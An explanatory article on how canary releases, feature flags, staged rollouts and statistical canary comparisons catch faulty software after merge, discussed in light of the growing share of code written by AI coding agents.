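# Canary releases, feature flags and staged rollout as a check on AI-written code after merge

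## What happens to a code change after it is merged

Canary releases, feature flags and staged rollouts are ways of releasing new software gradually. A company that runs an online service installs a changed version on a few machines, or shows it to a few users, and compares its behavior with that of the old version. If the new version does harm, the company withdraws it; otherwise the company extends it to more users until everyone has it. Operators adopted these methods because no test environment reproduces everything that real users do. More recently, some engineers have also used them to try to catch problems that human reviewers miss, because AI coding agents (programs that write and edit code on a person's instructions) now produce changes faster than people can read them.

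### From merge to full release

When an author merges a change, it joins the shared version of the program from which the company builds its releases. Usually a colleague has already reviewed the code. Everything after the merge can run without anyone's attention. Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, described the process there in *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*, a June 2020 article that AWS (2021) reprinted in its comments to NIST, the US standards agency. She writes that once she has merged a change, she usually forgets about it and moves on to her next task.

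At AWS, merging a change starts a pipeline, a fixed series of automated steps. The pipeline builds the program, tests it, and installs it in several rehearsal environments that imitate production, the machines that serve real customers. It then installs, or deploys, the new version on production machines. The first deploy goes to a single virtual machine or a similarly small unit, which typically handles at most ten percent of the requests in its area. This small share is the canary. Engineers measure it alongside the control, a comparable share that stays on the old version. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running reliable services, makes comparing the two central to the method, while AWS relies more on fixed limits.

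Those limits are health checks, rules that turn a production measurement into a pass or a fail. An AWS team typically sets an alarm to go off when the share of failed requests, the response time, the processor load or a similar measure crosses a threshold. If the alarm goes off during a deploy, the pipeline performs a rollback, which returns production to the earlier version. The rollback has often started before the on-call engineer picks up the alert. A health check can also fail when the change is harmless. Such a false alarm delays the change, and after a run of them engineers learn to ignore the system.

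A change that has run without trouble for its first hour on one machine has still been tested by only a small fraction of real use. The pipeline therefore continues with a staged rollout, which exposes the change to more users in steps, with a decision at each step to continue, wait or withdraw it. AWS divides its service into Regions, which are geographical groups of data centres, and each Region into zones. The first wave goes to a Region with little traffic, and the second to a busy one, where customers are likely to use all of the new code. In Liguori's example, three Regions follow together, then up to twelve, then the rest. Within each Region, the pipeline updates one zone at a time. The staged rollout is meant to limit the blast radius, which is how much of the service, or how many users, a fault can affect before something stops it.

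The pipeline waits between stages while engineers watch the change, a period they call bake time. The usual minimum at AWS is one hour for each one-machine stage, 12 hours after the first wave, and two to four hours for each later wave. The pipeline can also wait for a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function, because an hour in which nobody used the new code is little evidence that it works. The longest waits come early, when the team knows least about the change. A change takes four or five business days to reach every Region, and longer for the largest or most critical services. The pipeline also avoids starting deployments at night and on weekends, because recovery after an automatic rollback sometimes needs a person.

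### Deploying without releasing

Deploying a change installs the new code, while releasing it makes the new behaviour available to users, which may happen days or weeks later. Teams usually separate the two with a feature flag, a setting that controls whether a piece of code runs and for whom, and that can be changed without a new deploy. For example, if the flag is on for a user, the program shows the new dashboard, and otherwise it shows the old one. A team can deploy with the flag off and turn it on later for a few people. AWS points out in its guidance to customers that the team can then turn the flag off again without rolling anything back.

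Vercel, a company that hosts websites and also sells a flag service, has published the rollout schedule its own team uses for v0, an AI tool for building web applications. The developer who built a feature sees it first, then the internal team. The flag then opens the feature to 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, for six hours each, and then to everyone, so the rollout to outside users takes a day. The v0 team has hundreds of flags active at any moment, and some of them are kill switches, which are flags kept for turning something off in an emergency. In *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026), a software blogger who writes as paddo points out that a kill switch helps only if someone built it in beforehand, because adding one during an outage takes the kind of deploy the team is trying to avoid.

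Vercel's customers can also stage whole deploys, without flags. Vercel's *Rolling Releases* documentation describes how the platform sends a chosen share of visitors to the new version and sets a cookie so that each visitor keeps getting the same version. The team compares the two versions and promotes the new one by hand or on a timer. The sample settings in a companion Vercel guide send 10% of traffic to the new version for five minutes, then 50% for ten minutes, then all of it.

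One published schedule lasts 15 minutes, another a day and a third most of a working week, and all three can be reasonable. A busy site may get enough requests in five minutes to expose a page that fails to load, and a small shop loses little if it chooses the wrong schedule for its website. But 15 minutes cannot reveal a fault that takes an hour to build up, and how much any wait reveals depends on the traffic that arrives during it.

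### Blue-green deployment, shadow traffic and A/B tests

Several neighbouring techniques share parts with the canary, and people mix up the names.

In a blue-green deployment, the operator keeps two complete copies of production, one serving users and one idle. The operator installs the new version on the idle copy, then switches all traffic to it. Switching back is easy because the old copy is still there. However, this method requires twice the machinery and exposes every user to the new version at once. It also leaves no control group, so the operator can only compare measurements from before and after the switch, and Google warns that time is one of the biggest sources of change in such measurements. A service that looks worse on Monday than it did on Sunday may just have more users. An operator who moves traffic gradually gets the benefits of a canary release with the same equipment.

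Shadow traffic, which Google calls teeing, means copying live requests to the new version and discarding its responses. Users never see the new version's errors, so this is less risky for them than a canary release. It works poorly for systems that keep state between requests. For example, if the old and new versions share a cache, the copied requests fill it and make the new version look faster than it is.

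An A/B test has the same structure as a canary, with two groups and two versions, and Google describes canarying as effectively a form of A/B testing. Product teams run A/B tests to learn which version users prefer or buy more from, whereas a canary is used to find out whether the new version is broken. ConfigCat, another seller of feature flags, says canaries take minutes or hours and A/B tests take days. This is a fair rule of thumb, though the AWS schedule shows that a cautious rollout can last as long as an A/B test.

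### What limited exposure saves

The benefit of all this comes down to a multiplication:

failed requests = requests per hour × share of traffic exposed × share of exposed requests that the fault breaks × hours until withdrawal

Suppose a service handles 1 million requests an hour, and a new version has a fault that breaks 2% of the requests it handles. If the new version receives 1% of traffic and the operator finds the fault after an hour, it has handled 10,000 requests and 200 have failed. If it had received all the traffic, 20,000 would have failed. Limiting the rollout reduces the number of failures in proportion to the new version's share of traffic, but it doesn't improve the code.

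Releasing a change in stages only delays the damage if nobody detects the fault, and the same calculation shows how quickly the benefit shrinks once the fault gets past the first stage. Under v0's schedule, assuming that requests are spread evenly over users, withdrawing the change at the end of the six hours at 5% results in 6,000 failed requests. If nobody notices this fault until the end of the 50% stage, the total is 108,000.

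Failures get harder to detect as the canary gets smaller. Those 200 failures are 2% of the canary's requests but only 0.02% of the service's, far too few to stand out on a graph of the whole service. Google gives a similar example, in which a new version receives 5% of traffic and fails on 20% of those requests. The overall error rate is then 1%, which on some systems is indistinguishable from the normal background rate. Operators therefore have to record the canary's results separately and use statistics to tell a real difference from chance.

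Google's calculation also assumes that detection and rollback take about as long with a canary as without one. It covers only service availability and leaves out harms such as data leaks. A change that shows one customer another's medical records is a serious incident even at 1% exposure.

### The argument for relying on correction after the merge

These methods are older than coding agents, but the volume of code arriving at the merge has changed, and so has who writes it. According to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024. Google counted this itself, and the figure covers only its own code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cautions that nobody has measured the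 share for the industry. The closest figure it gives is from a survey by Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools, whose respondents guessed that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Fraga (2026) reports in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* that by October Pichai no longer found the percentage useful, and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead.

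At Google, engineers still have to approve what the AI writes, but they may not read it carefully. A team has limited hours for review, so if each member produces three times as much code, either review fills most of the working week or people begin to approve code they have only skimmed. There are signs that people are skimming, and that more code is merging without any review. The analytics company Faros AI, in data from 22,000 developers cited by paddo, found a 31.3% rise in changes merged with no review.

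In *Harness engineering* (2026), Ryan Lopopolo, an engineer at OpenAI, describes a product for which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line. Every change was therefore an agent-written change, meaning one that an AI agent mostly produced, whether or not a person reviewed it. The team began with an empty repository in August 2025. Five months later, it had merged about 1,500 changes and the repository held on the order of a million lines, or roughly 670 lines per change. At the team's average of 3.5 changes per engineer per day, each engineer would have had more than 2,300 new lines to read daily. The team's policy is that people may review changes but do not have to. Agents do nearly all of the reviewing, and few checks can hold up a merge. Lopopolo writes that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" where agents produce far more than people can attend to.

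He qualifies this claim more than people who repeat it usually do, saying that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with low output. The product was an internal beta with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers, so a broken feature did little harm. Corrections also sometimes took a lot of time. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor agent-written code, until it gave that work to agents too.

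The post also describes no canary or staged rollout. The corrections in it are mostly new changes, which an agent writes after someone or something has noticed a problem. The post supports the premise that repair can be less of a burden than delay, but it does little to show that production measurements will find what needs repair. The scarce resource on Lopopolo's team turned out to be people to check the product's quality.

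At CloudKitchens, which processes restaurant orders in real time, AI is writing more of the code. Its engineers Dauginis and Chen say in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that quality has not yet slipped, and they credit careful human inspection. If the trend continues, they argue, companies will want lighter safeguards than human inspection, such as a robust canary. Over 80% of the company's service releases go through a canary, which blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. Before the company had canaries, finding and reversing a faulty deploy by hand could take over an hour, and bad deploys caused well over three quarters of its outages.

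The figure of 1,100 stopped releases is striking but imprecise. Dauginis and Chen say that many of those releases could have hurt users, so some may have been harmless. Although the company tracks its false alarms, they do not publish the rate or separate AI-written changes from the rest. The figure does show that a canary can stop many releases, including some with changes that reviewers had approved.

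### The case for reading first

Chris Woodruff, a software architect, argues in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026) that developers understand a change about as fast as they did in 2016, so the extra code AI writes reaches production because it looked all right. Beyond individual bugs, he worries that a team can absorb only so much complexity, and that every line nobody has read uses up some of that capacity. When the system then fails in an unfamiliar way, nobody understands it well enough to repair it. A rollback restores an old version but does not give the team that understanding.

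Woodruff concedes that he cannot point to an outage that AI-written code caused, which is an obvious weakness in his case. Most of the outages that engineers have documented in detail have not been attributed to AI-written code either. They are evidence of the limits of release machinery, which handles a change the same way whoever wrote it.

AWS's practice is a better argument for code review than any outage. Its pipeline is among the most cautious that any company has described, and it blocks any change that no team member has reviewed. AWS calls this review critical because it is the last manual step. Besides looking for bugs, reviewers using a sample checklist consider whether existing monitoring will cover the change and whether the team could easily roll it back. They therefore judge before the merge whether correction after it will work. A team that drops review to save time and relies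 on the canary instead also loses this check on whether the canary can help.

Machines could do some of that checking, and people could read some of the code without reading all of it. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the software writer Martin Fowler's website about the OpenAI post of the same name, suggests that good tooling should direct human attention to where it matters most and need not try to eliminate it. That seems right, but it makes it more important to decide which faults a team can safely leave to be found in production.

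### Six conditions

Correction after the merge works for a given fault only if six conditions all hold. If any one of them fails, the fault causes damage even if the other five are met.

1. The fault shows in the measurements. The AWS alarms watch failures, delays and the load on machines. An invoice with the wrong total, delivered promptly and without an error message, moves none of them.

2. The change can be undone. Restoring the old program does not recall an email or return a payment, and it may not even run if the new version has deleted a column of the database that the old one reads.

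3. Every risky change passes through the stages. AWS sends settings and feature flags through the same sort of pipeline as code, but many companies do not. In four large outages between October 2025 and February 2026 that paddo examined, at Cloudflare, AWS, Microsoft's Azure and GitHub, the trigger was mostly a change of configuration or data, or a piece of automation, that the code pipeline did not govern.

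4. The system copes with the volume. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries muddy each other's results, and Vercel allows a project only one rolling release at once. A service that gives each canary an hour can then test 24 releases a day at most. Beyond that it must shorten the watch or bundle changes together, and a bundle makes the culprit harder to find.

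5. The fault appears while someone or something is still watching. A program that leaks a little memory with each request does harm from its first minute, yet it may run for a week before it crashes, and by then the bake time is over.

6. The conditions that trigger the fault occur during the rollout. Some defects do nothing at all until particular circumstances arise, and no length of watching helps if those circumstances stay away. Once such a defect has reached production it is a dormant fault. In July 2026 Microsoft shipped a fix to the servers that stand in front of its Microsoft 365 services, and the fix contained a bug that locked up the servers under a certain kind of load. The bug sat in production worldwide for over three months and hurt nobody, Woodruff recounts from the company's initial report. On 13 November the load arrived, and the outage lasted almost 24 hours. Rollback,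 staged release and feature flags were no use, because the change that had caused it was months old.

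## How a canary comparison tells a bad release from a good one

A fault can stop a rollout only if it changes some measurement by more than its normal variation. Error rates and response times vary throughout the day with the number of users, the state of the machines and chance. A release system therefore has to make the canary and the control as similar as possible and apply a statistical test to the difference between their measurements.

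### Choosing the control

A fault in a small canary barely changes the metrics for the whole service. If the canary receives 5% of traffic and a fault doubles its error rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the overall rate rises only to 0.105%. The monitoring system therefore has to report metrics for the old and new versions separately.

For a fair comparison, the canary needs to be measured against machines that started when it did. Machines that have been in production for days have filled their caches, the stores of recent results that save them from repeating work, so a newly started canary can look slow beside them even if its code is identical. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, part of the documentation for an open-source release platform, advises teams to start a control group on the old version at the same time as the canary, with the same number of machines and the same kind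 and amount of traffic. Both groups then warm up together, and little except the version differs between them. CloudKitchens does the same, and Dauginis and Chen explain that a fresh control lets them catch startup faults, such as unusual memory use.

A fixed limit of the kind AWS uses, such as 1% errors, needs no control and works well for large faults in steady measurements. If a measurement varies with the time of day, the owner has to set the limit above its normal level at the busiest hour, so the limit misses smaller faults at quiet hours. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparison with a control works better for slow faults and for faults that depend on traffic, because a surge of users affects both the canary and the control.

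However, the comparison cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, including some damage the canary does. The two groups usually share databases and networks. If the new version floods a shared database with queries, the database slows down for both groups, and the difference between canary and control stays close to zero. Google therefore recommends keeping some absolute limits as well.

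The measurements also have to cover only the time the canary is running. In one of Google's examples, an unrelated event causes some errors, and the operator then starts a 30-minute canary but judges it by errors per hour. The hourly figure includes errors from before the canary started, so a harmless release can fail.

### Google's Canary Analysis Service and Kayenta

Teams once made these comparisons by eye, and many still do. Kaul and Phillips, in *Introducing Kayenta*, object that people struggle to tell real problems from noise and cannot compare hundreds of graphs several times a day. Google's answer was the Canary Analysis Service (CAS), which already evaluated hundreds of thousands of production changes a day when Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, described it. CAS never changes anything in production. It works as follows:

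1. A separate rollout tool installs the change on part of a service. It tells CAS which machines form the canary, which form the control, and what period to compare.
2. CAS looks up the team's checks. Each check contains a general query, such as one for processor use, and CAS fills in the names of the machines in each group. If the team has written no checks, CAS works out what kind of program it is dealing with and runs standard ones, such as a comparison of crash rates.
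3. CAS fetches both sets of measurements, covering at least five minutes, and a statistical test turns each pair into a pass or a fail.
4. CAS discards any failure that its record of earlier releases shows to be normal for that service.
5. If any other check has failed, the whole evaluation fails. The rollout tool then rolls back, pauses or alerts a person.

The result is either pass or fail. Davidovič and Beyer left out a confidence score because every rollout tool would then have needed its own rule for how much confidence was enough. A pass means only that the canary is not meaningfully worse than the control, so a new version of an already unhealthy service can pass.

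Kayenta, which Google and Netflix released as open source in 2018, follows much the same steps but combines the results differently. In the typical arrangement that Kaul and Phillips describe, about 1% of traffic goes to the canary. The canary and the fresh control usually have three machines each, and the existing production machines stay as they are. Kayenta tests each measurement separately, then adds up the results into a score from 0 to 100, using weights the team has chosen. Spinnaker's suggested starting settings are a three-hour canary with a score every hour. A score below 75 at any point ends the canary immediately, and the last score must reach 95 for the release to pass. Teams can also have a person decide the cases in between.

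The weighting makes Kayenta less strict than CAS, where one bad check is enough to stop a release, and this can hide a serious fault. According to Spinnaker, if a team puts many measurements in one group and a single one fails, the group still passes. A release that loses payments could therefore pass because its memory use is good. Teams can prevent this by marking the most important measurements as critical, so that a failure in any of them brings the whole score to zero.

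### How many requests a test needs

A statistical test can raise a false alarm about a harmless release or miss a real fault. The usual convention is to test at the 5% level, which means that 5% of harmless releases fail by chance. A test with 80% power catches a fault of a given size four times out of five. For a comparison of error rates, these two choices determine how many requests each group must handle:

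requests per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the control's error rate and p₂ is the canary's. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The times below assume the canary and the control receive traffic at the same rate.

| Rise in error rate | Requests in each group | At 1 request a second | At 100 requests a second |
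|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 | 6.5 hours | 4 minutes |
| 0.1% to 0.11% | about 1.6 million | 19 days | 4.6 hours |

The smaller rise adds a tenth as many errors but takes 70 times as many requests to find. A busy service can therefore detect in an afternoon a rise that a quiet one could not detect in two weeks. At one request a second, a service receives only 3,600 requests in the one-hour minimum that AWS sets for a one-machine stage. By the same formula, that is enough to find a rise in the error rate from 0.1% to about 0.45%, but a release that only doubled the rate would usually get through.

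Real canaries need more requests than this, because the formula assumes that requests are independent. If one of three canary machines has a bad network connection, it affects a third of the group's requests, and the test result can make the new version look faulty when the machine is the cause.

By the same formula, a team watching only the service as a whole would need about 6.4 million requests before the deploy and as many after it to detect the rise from 0.1% to 0.105%. Although the whole service has 20 times the canary's traffic, this would take about 14 times as long as comparing the canary with the control, even if nothing else changed in the meantime.

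The same thing happens inside the canary when a fault affects only one feature. Suppose 1% of requests go to a page for updating payment cards, and the new version breaks a tenth of them. The canary's error rate roughly doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the team needs 23,500 requests to establish the increase. If the team measures that page separately, its error rate goes from 0.1% to about 10%, and around 100 requests to the page are enough, which arrive within the canary's first 10,000 requests.

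CloudKitchens' monitoring measures each type of call separately, so its tests often have little data. The company began with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the readings from both groups together and checks whether one group's readings tend to be higher. For error rates, it later added Fisher's exact test, which uses the counts of successes and failures directly. Dauginis and Chen found Fisher's test much better on small amounts of data.

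Kayenta's tests use a series of readings for each measurement, such as the error rate in each minute. Spinnaker's guidance recommends at least 50 readings per measurement in each run. At one reading a minute, collecting them takes at least 50 minutes however busy the service is, which is why the guidance is to plan for several hours. If a canary receives 100 requests a second, four minutes of traffic is enough to detect a doubled error rate, but the canary keeps serving the faulty version for most of an hour.

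### Checking the result more than once

The calculation above assumes that the team tests once, after all the requests have arrived. But Netflix's developers ran Kayenta's tests repeatedly during a canary to catch faults early, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022).

The 5% guarantee covers a single test, so it doesn't hold when the test is repeated. As data come in, the difference between the two groups grows and shrinks by chance. Each extra test is another opportunity to catch a large difference, and a developer who stops the release at the first failure never sees that difference shrink again.

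Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical, and tested for a difference at the 5% level after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. The Mann–Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 of the 100 canaries. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, did so in 64. Few teams would test that often, but the simulation shows that repeated checking can raise the false alarm rate far above the nominal 5%.

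Netflix's solution was a sequential test, in which the 5% covers all the looks together, however many there are. It raised no false alarms in the same simulation. The method estimates what share of measurements falls below each possible value, for example what share of films starts within two seconds, and puts a margin of error around the estimate. For one group of n observations and a false-alarm rate of α, the margins are:

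single look: √[ln(2/α) ÷ 2n]

any number of looks: 0.85 × √{[ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)] ÷ n}

With 10,000 observations and α at 5%, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points for a single look and 2.8 for a sequential test, which allows any number of looks. The canary fails if the margins around the two groups don't overlap at some value. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, a sequential test needs about four times as much data to match the precision of a single look, but it lets the operator stop a badly broken release as soon as the evidence is clear.

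The test also needs a stopping rule for harmless releases, because otherwise it would run forever. The developer chooses a difference too small to matter, and the canary passes once the test has ruled out anything larger.

Lindon and colleagues describe two faults that the method caught. One release made films slower to start. The test detected this after 65 seconds, although the median delay had grown by somewhere between 11 and 255 milliseconds. Another release stopped playback on several kinds of device, and the test detected that in 11 seconds. The researchers estimate that the existing tests would have needed at least 30 minutes in each case.

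The tests also cover two kinds of fault that a comparison of average errors would miss. A release can make the longest delays longer without changing the average, which mostly hurts people with slow connections, so the Netflix method compares the whole range of delays. To detect the playback failure, it compared the gaps between successful starts. When a film fails to start, the gap before the next success grows, even if the device never reports an error.

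Netflix picked both cases, and both involve large numbers of measurements. Lindon and colleagues say that a rarely used device takes longer to judge, and that viewing habits may change enough during a long test to undermine an assumption behind the method. They do not report how many faults the tests missed in production. Still, for a busy service, the reduction from half an hour to about a minute is large, and the number of failed requests falls in the same proportion.

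### The cost of measuring everything

A team worried about missing faults may be tempted to test every measurement it has. Each additional test brings its own chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that a harmless release fails at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measurements, but even with 12 independent tests, the chance of at least one false failure is 46%. Most measurements are related, so the real chance is usually lower, but a system that stops a release after any single failure would still stop many harmless ones.

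The standard correction is to make each test stricter. Testing each of the 20 measurements at 0.25% brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. However, the canary then needs about 45,000 requests to detect a doubling of the error rate from 0.1% with the same power, nearly twice as many as before. Kayenta's weighted score is an alternative to stricter tests. With 20 equally weighted measurements, one failure would leave a score of 95, which just passes, whether that failure was a false alarm or the only sign of a real fault.

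Davidovič and Beyer found that good measurements, which hold steady when a service is healthy and change sharply when it isn't, are surprisingly rare. Most of what Google's systems record is useful only for tracing a particular problem, and teams generally got better results from a few key measurements. However, a team can miss a fault that shows up only in the measurements it leaves out.

CAS reduces false alarms by adjusting itself to each service. If a measurement regularly differs by more than 1% between two healthy groups, CAS stops treating such a difference as a failure. This spares engineers from tuning the tests by hand, but Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that if someone keeps retrying a faulty release, CAS will eventually treat the fault as normal and let the release pass.

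### False alarms at Meta

Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, relies more on the teams that own its thousands of services. Its Service Health Checker evaluates every code and configuration change on its way into production. Each check has three parts:

- A templated query says what to measure, such as the share of failed requests, without naming any machines. The release system fills in which machines have the new version and which form the control. The same check therefore works on a 1% canary and on a whole region.
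- A threshold turns the measurement into a pass or a fail. It can be a fixed limit or a comparison with the control, and the owner can allow for a few stray readings and decide what happens if data are missing.
- A rule says at which stages of the rollout the check applies. An owner might skip the smallest canary, where there is too little traffic to support a conclusion.

At the end of each rollout stage, the release system checks whether the release passed or failed. Most of Meta's systems roll back after a failure, while some pause and call an engineer.

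Once most teams were using the checker, its false alarms became the main problem. KL and colleagues trace them to limits so tight that ordinary variation crossed them, groups of machines too small to give stable readings, and trouble in other services that the owner could not fix. Each false alarm held up the releases waiting behind it, a problem that grows with the number of changes. Engineers stopped investigating the alarms, and some asked to delete their checks.

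Other checks went wrong because the service changed and nobody updated them. A new dependency or a different mix of requests can leave a check measuring something that no longer matters. KL and colleagues call this "drift". A check that has drifted may raise no alarms, so its owner has no reason to look at it.

Meta responded by estimating, for every check, how often its failures were false alarms and how many real faults it caught. It based these estimates on both engineers' judgements and what happened next, such as whether the team released the same change again after a rollback. Owners could replay a proposed check against 30 days of past measurements, including known incidents, to see what it would have caught and how often it would have been wrong. Most owners never changed the standard checks that came with a new service, so improving those defaults did more good than helping individual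 teams.

Over one year, the false-positive rate across the company fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers then classified 500 randomly chosen failures by hand and found that the company's figures understated the rate by 0.5%.

The paper doesn't make clear what the 2.7% is a percentage of. The validation sampled failures, which suggests that Meta meant the share of failures that were false. In that case, 27 of every 1,000 rollbacks were unnecessary. But the figure could also be the share of harmless changes that failed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 changes are faulty and the checks catch all 100. A 2.7% failure rate among the 9,900 harmless changes would add 267 false alarms, so nearly three in four alarms would be false.

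KL and colleagues do not publish the share of real faults that the checks caught, either before or after Meta's improvement. A company can always reduce false alarms by loosening its checks, which KL and colleagues warn against. The replays of past incidents make it less likely that Meta's improvement came mainly from looser checks, but outsiders cannot rule that out without knowing the share of real faults caught.

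At Google, people have disregarded a failed canary and pushed out a broken release. Davidovič and Beyer attribute this largely to mistrust of complicated automation. The CAS team responded by adding a plain-language explanation to each failure. CloudKitchens sorts its checks by how much it trusts them. A failure in a critical check triggers an immediate rollback, while a failure in a less proven check alerts the responsible engineer, who decides what to do. New checks only record their results until the company knows how reliable they are.

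A team can also test its canary system before relying on it. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley, engineers at the navigation company Waze and at Google Cloud, suggest releasing a deliberately broken version, which should fail, and releasing the current version as a canary against itself. They say the second should always pass, but a single test at the 5% level fails one identical pair in 20 by design. If identical versions fail much more often than the tests allow, something is wrong with the comparison.

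### Faults that a comparison misses

A canary comparison misses some faults no matter how much traffic the canary receives. If a release at CloudKitchens accidentally deletes an endpoint (an address at which a service accepts one type of request), the canary produces no measurements for that endpoint to compare with the control's. The system also cannot distinguish an accidental deletion from a deliberate one.

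A change to the format of shared data can make a bad release look better than the control. Dauginis and Chen have seen outages in which the canary wrote data in a new format that the old version could not read. The canary could read both formats, so it had fewer errors than the control. A test for whether the canary is worse than the control would have passed the release that was causing the outage.

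CloudKitchens now also follows its most important requests through its services and compares how many succeed and how long they take. This catches damage outside the service being released. Meta uses past measurements to work out which services depend on each other, and runs the affected services' checks as well as those of the service being changed. A team using CAS can compare the machines that receive requests from the canary with those that receive requests from the control. All of these methods still depend on someone deciding what to measure and on the fault appearing before the bake time ends.

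### How many incidents canaries prevent

Davidovič and Beyer say that the CAS team struggled to judge whether the system was worth having, because when a canary prevents an outage, nobody knows how bad it would have been. The team considered ignoring some failures on purpose and comparing the results, but decided that too many other things affect the size of an outage for this to give a clear answer. Instead, it reviewed reports of large outages that CAS had failed to prevent and asked which missing features would have stopped them.

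"Canary Analysis Service" concludes that CAS, the Google system it describes, has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to need a formal report. Groups at Google that did not use CAS had noticeably more such outages. The groups themselves may partly explain the difference, because CAS came built into all of Google's main release tools and a group that avoided it was probably unusual in other ways.

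The first version of CloudKitchens' canary prevented several dozen production bugs a month. After the improvements described above, the company caught 82% more bad releases in the third quarter of 2025 than in the second, with 28% more canary releases, or about 42% more bad releases caught per canary release. Dauginis and Chen credit the better checks, which is plausible, but the number would also have risen if more of the releases had been bad or if the canary had stopped more harmless ones. They do not publish the total number of releases, and their account gives the share that goes through a canary as over 80% in one place and nearly three-quarters in another.

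Slack reports that many of its automatic rollbacks kept the effect on customers below ten minutes. Its engineers spent a quarter building automatic monitoring and another confirming that the alerts matched real harm to customers before they moved on to automatic rollback.

The only estimate of the share of incidents that canaries prevent comes from Waze. In an article from around 2018, Davidovich and Chamley report Waze's estimate that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users notice. They do not explain how Waze arrived at the figure, which predates coding agents. If it is roughly right, canaries helped Waze mainly by preventing failures that users would have noticed.

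## Feature flags and rollback: what can be undone, and how fast

When a health check fails, the team can undo the change by turning off a feature flag, redeploying the old version or writing a new fix. These methods differ in how long they take and how much else they undo, and none reverses everything a faulty version has done.

### How a program reads a flag

In the program's code, a flag is a condition with two branches:

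```
if flag_is_on("new-tax", user):
    tax = new_calculation(order)
else:
    tax = old_calculation(order)
```

The program looks up a feature flag each time it reaches the condition that uses it, so a new setting can take effect on the next request. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, recommends that "off" should always mean the old behaviour. An engineer undoing a change in an emergency then always turns the flag off. How quickly this works depends on where the setting is stored. If it is in a file that ships with the program, changing it usually takes another deploy, so many companies keep their flags in a database or in a service that sends each change to every machine.

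To turn a flag on for 5% of users, the program has to pick the same 5% every time. Unleash's *Stickiness*, part of the documentation for an open-source flag system, describes the usual method. Unleash puts the user's ID and the flag's name through a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The result is a number from 0 to 100, and the user gets the feature if it is no higher than the rollout percentage. If a user called Maria gets 17 for the flag "new-checkout", and the rollout goes from 5% to 10% to 25%, she first sees the new checkout at 25%.

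If the team finds a fault at 25%, drops to 0% and later returns to 25% with a repaired version, Maria is in the group again. The team can check that the repair works for the people who had the problem, but those people also suffer every failed attempt. Maria's number will be different for another flag, because the flag's name is part of the calculation. If her number were the same for every flag, and likewise for other users, the same few people would get every new feature first, and it would be hard to tell which feature was causing their problems. LaunchDarkly's *How Percentage Rollouts Work* describes a similar method, used in a commercial service, that also adds a hidden value, called a salt, to the text.

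The method fails when the program has no ID for the user. Unleash then picks a random number at each lookup, and Cloudflare's flag service also assigns users at random. A visitor could see the new checkout on one page and the old one on the next, and would then be in both the canary and the control.

A flag that controls a change to stored data may need to apply to more than one user at a time. The code-hosting company GitHub usually turns such a flag on for a whole repository, according to its *How we ship code faster and safer with feature flags* (2021). Otherwise, for example, some people sharing a repository would store a new kind of timestamp in it and others would not.

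Hodgson distinguishes flags by purpose. A release flag hides unfinished or risky code, and he thinks it should rarely last more than a week or two. An experiment flag divides users for an A/B test and has to stay unchanged until the test has enough data, which takes hours or weeks. A kill switch, which a shop might use to turn off product recommendations when its site is overloaded, may stay for years. One online retailer Hodgson worked with switched off many non-critical features just before a popular product went on sale. Doing this regularly shows that the switches work, but a release flag may never have been turned off before something breaks.

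### Three ways back

| Way back | Usual time | What it undoes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off a flag | Seconds | The code behind that flag | A flag already in place, and an old path that works |
| Redeploy the old version | Minutes, sometimes over an hour | Every change in the new version | An old version that can run on today's data |
| Write a new fix | Hours or days | Only the fault, if the fix is right | A diagnosis, a new change and another deploy |

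GitHub says that turning off a feature flag takes seconds, while a rollback takes minutes and holds up other teams' deploys. A rollback can also remove those teams' work. If a version contains 20 changes and one is faulty, redeploying the old version removes the 19 harmless ones too, which may include a security fix.

In the earlier example of a service with 1 million requests an hour, a fault that reached every user broke 20,000 requests in an hour, or about 333 a minute. If the team notices after that hour, turning off a flag in ten seconds adds about 56 more failures, a ten-minute rollback adds about 3,300, and a fix that takes six hours adds 120,000. Turning off the flag and rolling back are both far better than waiting for a fix, but the choice between them matters less than how soon the team notices, unless each failure does serious harm.

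### What flags cost

Ten independent flags can be on or off in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If a program's tests take ten minutes, running them on every combination takes about a week. Hodgson argues that this is unnecessary because most flags do not affect each other. He suggests testing the settings the team expects in production, the same settings with the new flags off, and often the settings with every flag on. GitHub runs its tests twice, once with all flags off by default and once with all of them on.

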